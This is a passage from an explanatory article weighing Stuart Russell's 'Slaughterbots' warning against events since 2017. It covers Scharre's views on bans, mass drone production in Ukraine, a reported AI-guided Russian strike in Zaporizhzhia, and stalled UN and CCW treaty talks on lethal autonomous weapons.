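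They explain such successes by asking whether states want a ban and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. A workable ban needs a clear rule that armies can follow and a way to check whether others are obeying it. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

Chemical weapons meet most of these criteria fairly well. They have some military value, if only because soldiers fight badly in gas masks, but most states think the suffering and the risk of retaliation outweigh it. The rule "no gas" is easy to understand, and it builds on bans on poison that are thousands of years old. The Convention also provides for inspections.

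Autonomous weapons do worse, especially on verification. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a weapon with advanced software can look the same as one without it. Even if inspectors examined the software, its owner could install a different version after they left, whereas a chemical plant is much harder to convert quickly.

Dual use, meaning that the same parts serve civilian and military purposes, weakens Russell's comparison but perhaps doesn't defeat it. Many industrial chemicals also have peaceful uses, and the Convention deals with this by banning their use as weapons. Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that limits on the wartime use of aircraft and submarines failed for reasons other than their civilian uses. States can promise not to build a particular weapon without giving up the technology in it.

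Such a promise binds governments, but Russell also wants the treaty to keep weapons from terrorists. Dual use matters much more for that purpose, because suppliers have to tell dangerous customers from harmless ones. A company could reasonably ask why someone wants 50,000 finished drones, but suppliers of cameras, motors and computer chips have far more legitimate customers and much less reason to ask. Russell's customer checks would probably work better for complete weapons than for parts, so the treaty would do most to prevent a company like StratoEnergetics from openly selling its product. That would still be useful, since the film's attackers seem to have used a manufactured weapon.

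To get around the verification problem, Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could prohibit all armed small drones, autonomous or not. Inspectors would then not need to examine the software. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, not only those carrying nuclear warheads. But armies would also have to give up piloted drones, which Russia and Ukraine now use extensively, so by the study's own criteria such a ban would be very hard to win.

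### Has Scharre changed his mind?

Scharre has moved towards Russell on antipersonnel weapons, but not on a complete ban. In 2017 he dismissed the idea that governments would mass-produce microdrones for mass killing, and in 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that he did not share Russell's concerns about small antipersonnel weapons. In 2024, however, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "massive hordes" of autonomous weapons could kill thousands of people at a time if a state wanted to punish a civilian population or did not care about civilian deaths. He still did not predict that governments would mass-produce microdrones for this purpose, but he now treated mass killing by a state as a serious danger.

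He also proposed that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people, one of five measures in the essay. The others were:

- a minimum standard of human involvement in decisions to kill;
- shared methods for testing military AI;
- human control over nuclear weapons;
- rules to prevent incidents between autonomous drones.

Scharre wrote that attempts to ban autonomous weapons completely were "likely futile" because their military value was too great. He noted that Russia and the United States both opposed such a treaty, and thought a ban without the major military powers would be meaningless.

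Scharre's main argument for the narrower ban differed from the film's. He worried about mistakes, because a machine may not be able to tell a fighter from a farmer protecting his land, or a real surrender from a false one. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in an interview that a soldier can climb out of a tank and run away from a weapon that targets tanks, but "you can't stop being a person". He thought armies could more easily do without weapons that target people, although he acknowledged that jamming in Ukraine gave them a military reason to want some.

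Russell's and Scharre's proposals are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Russell had been open to a treaty limited to antipersonnel weapons from the start. Scharre reached a similar position by a different route and more tentatively, telling 80,000 Hours that an antipersonnel ban was "worth exploring".

In the same interview, Scharre accepted the premise behind Russell's idea of scalability, saying that one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous drones. But he added that someone still has to manufacture, transport and maintain them. He found swarms concerning and wanted international rules for them, but said they were "not really the scary stuff". He was more afraid that AI would help people make biological weapons, which might kill millions or even billions.

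## How far have events since 2017 matched the warning?

Russell's warning has come partly true. Factories now make small attack drones by the million, and Russia and Ukraine both appear to have tested drones that choose their own targets. But people still fly most of the drones in their war, and as of December 2026 there was no public record of a mass-casualty attack by autonomous microdrones.

### How the forecasts turned out

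In December 2017 Russell guessed that a crash programme would take less than two years to produce a weapon like the film's. There is no public sign that any government has tried, so his guess remains untested. The war in Ukraine is an indirect comparison, since jamming and attacks on pilots give both armies strong reasons to want drones that need no pilot. More than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion, both were still only testing them. That makes two years look too short, though Choussat's weapon for indiscriminate killing could be much cruder than an army's.

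Russia's ambassador told Russell at the premiere that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Less than nine years later, Russian forces were apparently attacking a Ukrainian city with drones that picked their own targets. Those drones were far bigger than the ones in the film, but the ambassador's estimate now looks much too long.

Russell also put the chance of a ban within a decade at less than 50%. That decade ends in December 2027, and in November 2026 the members of the CCW gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible agreement. Governments could now agree on a ban within the decade only by negotiating it very quickly outside the CCW.

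In February 2018 Scharre expected armed groups to carry out larger and more autonomous drone attacks, but not attacks on the scale of mass destruction. Armed groups' attacks have since grown larger and have so far stayed below that scale, but there is little evidence that they have begun to use drones that select their own targets.

### Cheap drones by the million

Ukraine reportedly built about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure may be unreliable, because it matches the purchasing target the defence ministry had announced for that year. A basic small attack drone costs roughly $500. At that price, the film's $25 million order would buy 50,000 drones, fewer than Weaver's estimate implied but still in the tens of thousands that Russell had in mind.

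These drones have become Ukraine's main weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in the summer of 2026, said they caused about 95% of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He also said he had raised the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology from 60% to 90%. Fedorov is Ukraine's best-known advocate of robot warfare and was defending his record, so the casualty figure may be too high. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment.

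The claim that cheap drones would matter in war has held up well, but the drones used since then differ from the film's in most other respects.

| | Microdrones in the film | Most small attack drones in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fit in a hand | From a dinner plate to a model aeroplane |
| Range | Short, since so small a machine can carry little power | Several miles or more |
| Guidance | Find and choose their victims themselves | A human pilot, sometimes with machine guidance at the end |
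| Purpose | Killing selected civilians | Killing soldiers and destroying vehicles |

The last row has a grim exception. In May 2025 the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with small drones in and around Kherson. The attacks had killed almost 150 people since the previous July, and the Commission called them crimes against humanity. Whatever Russia first bought the drones for, it used them against civilians, as Russell and his co-authors had warned Scharre a government might.

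The number of deaths also fits Russell's argument about pilots. Piloted drones killed almost 150 civilians, a few at a time, over about ten months in a city within easy reach of an army with huge numbers of drones. A shortage of pilots is only one possible reason the toll wasn't higher, since residents also took cover and Ukrainian forces jammed many of the drones.

The United States has been slower to acquire cheap drones in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. In December 2025 the Pentagon began a programme of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones over roughly two years. That would be a large stock, but the Pentagon intends to use it against other armed forces.

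### Who chooses the target?

In most attacks in Ukraine, a pilot watches a video feed, finds the target and steers the drone into it. On some drones, once the pilot has picked a target, software can steer the last stretch, even if jamming breaks the connection. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, described these drones as increasingly common at the front by January 2026. News reports often describe any drone with AI in it as autonomous, even when a pilot picks the target.

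Guidance of this kind makes a drone harder to stop by jamming, but it does little to make killing scalable in Russell's sense. Someone still has to fly each drone to the area and decide what it should hit, so an army with a million such drones will need people to find a million targets.

Drones that find their own targets would remove that limit, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* in June 2026 about a test two years earlier, with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated the account as unconfirmed. If the account is true,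 drones were choosing human targets by mid-2024 without distinguishing one person from another, which would make them closer to Choussat's crude weapon than to the film's precise one.

Fedorov described Ukraine's later work more cautiously. He told Kramer that the country had tested a drone in Russian-occupied Crimea that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it.

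There is even less evidence of swarms. In September 2025 Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of a night attack in which three Ukrainian drones decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. The report described it as the first use of such a swarm in combat. The attack shows that three drones can coordinate in battle, but it is little evidence about whether thousands could do so over a city.

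### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of deaths caused by an autonomous drone comes from Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Seven weeks later Kramer (2026) reported in a *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that software had guided the drone responsible. Russian operators had sent it towards the station, but Ukrainian officials and drone experts said it then chose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

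Investigators thought so partly because the drones that attacked the city had cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for communicating with a pilot. The software was not encrypted, and officials said they could see which kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise. Officials showed reporters the remains of two of the drones that had failed to explode, and the computers' manufacturer confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that they were its product.

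The photographs show that Russia was putting capable computers into drones, but they do not show what the software decided on 6 July. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian investigators for that, and they represent one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A computer could also help a drone navigate without choosing a target. The main evidence that this one did choose is the officials' reading of its software, which they have not published for others to check.

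The claim that these deaths were the first of their kind is narrower than some headlines suggested. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described them more broadly as the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Neither version excludes earlier deaths caused by Ukrainian drones, including those reported near Chasiv Yar. The day after the investigation appeared, the UN's Geneva office still called reports of fully autonomous drones in battle "unconfirmed" in UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapons controls*.

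Even if every detail is right, the strike only partly resembles the film. People had chosen the petrol station, so the drone selected a target within a small area rather than searching a city for victims. It was trained to recognise objects, not people. It also missed, hitting a wall on the way to the station, and the explosion killed people it had not selected. These deaths fit Scharre's later worry about machine error better than they fit the precise killing in the film.

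The drones were probably not a swarm either. Meduza reported that about six were flying together and none was transmitting radio signals, which suggests that they were launched together but did not coordinate with each other.

The case also shows a gap in the antipersonnel ban that FLI called for with its sequel and Scharre later proposed. A drone designed to attack propane tanks is not an antipersonnel weapon, even if it kills three people, so a treaty limited to weapons that target people would not cover it. The attack could still be illegal, because existing law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects.

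The strike supports Russell most clearly on cost. The computers sell for a few hundred dollars. Their manufacturer does not sell them in Russia, but it told Kramer that they were widely available through resellers. If the software works, adding one to a $500 drone would make it autonomous for a total of less than about $1,000.

### How many drones get through?

Scharre had argued that defences would blunt an attack, and in Ukraine they do. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. So 20% to 40% arrived, compared with the 50% Aguirre had assumed. At $500 a drone, that works out to $1,250 to $2,500 for each one that reached its target, and not all of those killed someone.

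The drones have remained worth buying despite these severe losses. Ukraine responded by buying more, as Russell had said a buyer would. The figures also come from attacks on soldiers who expect drones and have jammers and shelter. Jamming causes many of the failures, and it would be less effective against autonomous drones. An unprepared city might stop fewer autonomous drones, or it might stop more if the software proved easy to fool. Nobody has published a trial that would settle which is more likely.

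Larger, long-range drones are a separate problem. Ukraine's air force usually reports stopping more than 80% of those that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, though its count can include decoys. An advanced air-defence missile can cost around $4 million, about a hundred times as much as the drone it destroys, while Ukraine's newer interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each. Weaver hoped in 2017 that governments would fund cheap defences of this sort, but they were produced in quantity only because of the war in Ukraine.

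Ordinary people have adapted too. Firstpost published a photograph from August 2025 of a nursery in Belgorod, a Russian city near the border, with netting across its front to protect it from Ukrainian drones. The netting resembles Scharre's chicken wire and supports his prediction that people will accept inconvenient protections when the threat is serious enough.

### What have armed groups done?

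Armed groups have killed many more people with drones than they had when Scharre made his forecast. In October 2023 a drone attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killed at least 89 people, according to the Syrian health ministry. The government blamed armed groups, but none claimed responsibility. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher, Sudan, killed more than 70 people. Local rescuers and medics blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army.

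There is no good evidence that the drones in either attack chose their own targets, and neither attack needed thousands of them. As Russell conceded, a small attack does not require autonomy, so even a death toll of 50 or 100 would not show that slaughterbots had been used.

State help also matters. The Houthi movement in Yemen has carried out one of the longest drone campaigns by any armed group, against Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and ships in the Red Sea, and Iran has supplied it with weapons and expertise. The Rapid Support Forces fight on the scale of an army, and UN experts and several governments say they have had foreign backing. Neither group is much like the film's unidentified attackers. No group is known to have assembled tens of thousands of autonomous weapons, with or without a government's help.

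### Treaty talks

Diplomats have moved more slowly than the armies. In December 2021, less than three weeks after FLI released its sequel, countries at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference could not agree to start negotiating new rules (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Supporters of a treaty then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed every vote in the UN General Assembly by a wide margin. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states supported the first resolution in 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). Support fell to 161 states in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), then rose to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots,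 *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

Support for the resolutions has been broad from the start but has not grown, and the countries outside the majority matter most. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those that abstained, and Human Rights Watch noted that many of the abstainers were investing heavily in military AI. In 2025 the United States also voted against the resolution. The resolutions call for less than a ban, but the 2025 text lists the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" among the risks, which is one of FLI's main fears.

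On 25 August 2026, UN secretary-general Guterres and Red Cross president Spoljaric repeated a joint appeal from three years earlier. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans, and that negotiations on a binding treaty "must begin now". They asked for prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others but, as PBS reported, did not call for a blanket ban.

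On 5 September the CCW's expert talks ended with an agreed text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty negotiations. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries accepted it. That is the CCW's whole membership, so Russia and the United States did not block the text, although Stop Killer Robots accused both of trying to weaken it. A shared definition is an advance after more than a decade of argument about what the talks should cover, but it does not oblige any country to give up a weapon.

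At the Seventh Review Conference in November, the members had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but their proposal failed. The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view.

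Tegmark, whose institute had paid for both films, did see it that way. He complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Activists told ABC News that in a few places armies had already used drones that strike independently, but had not deployed them widely. Governments may still have time to write rules before these weapons become common.
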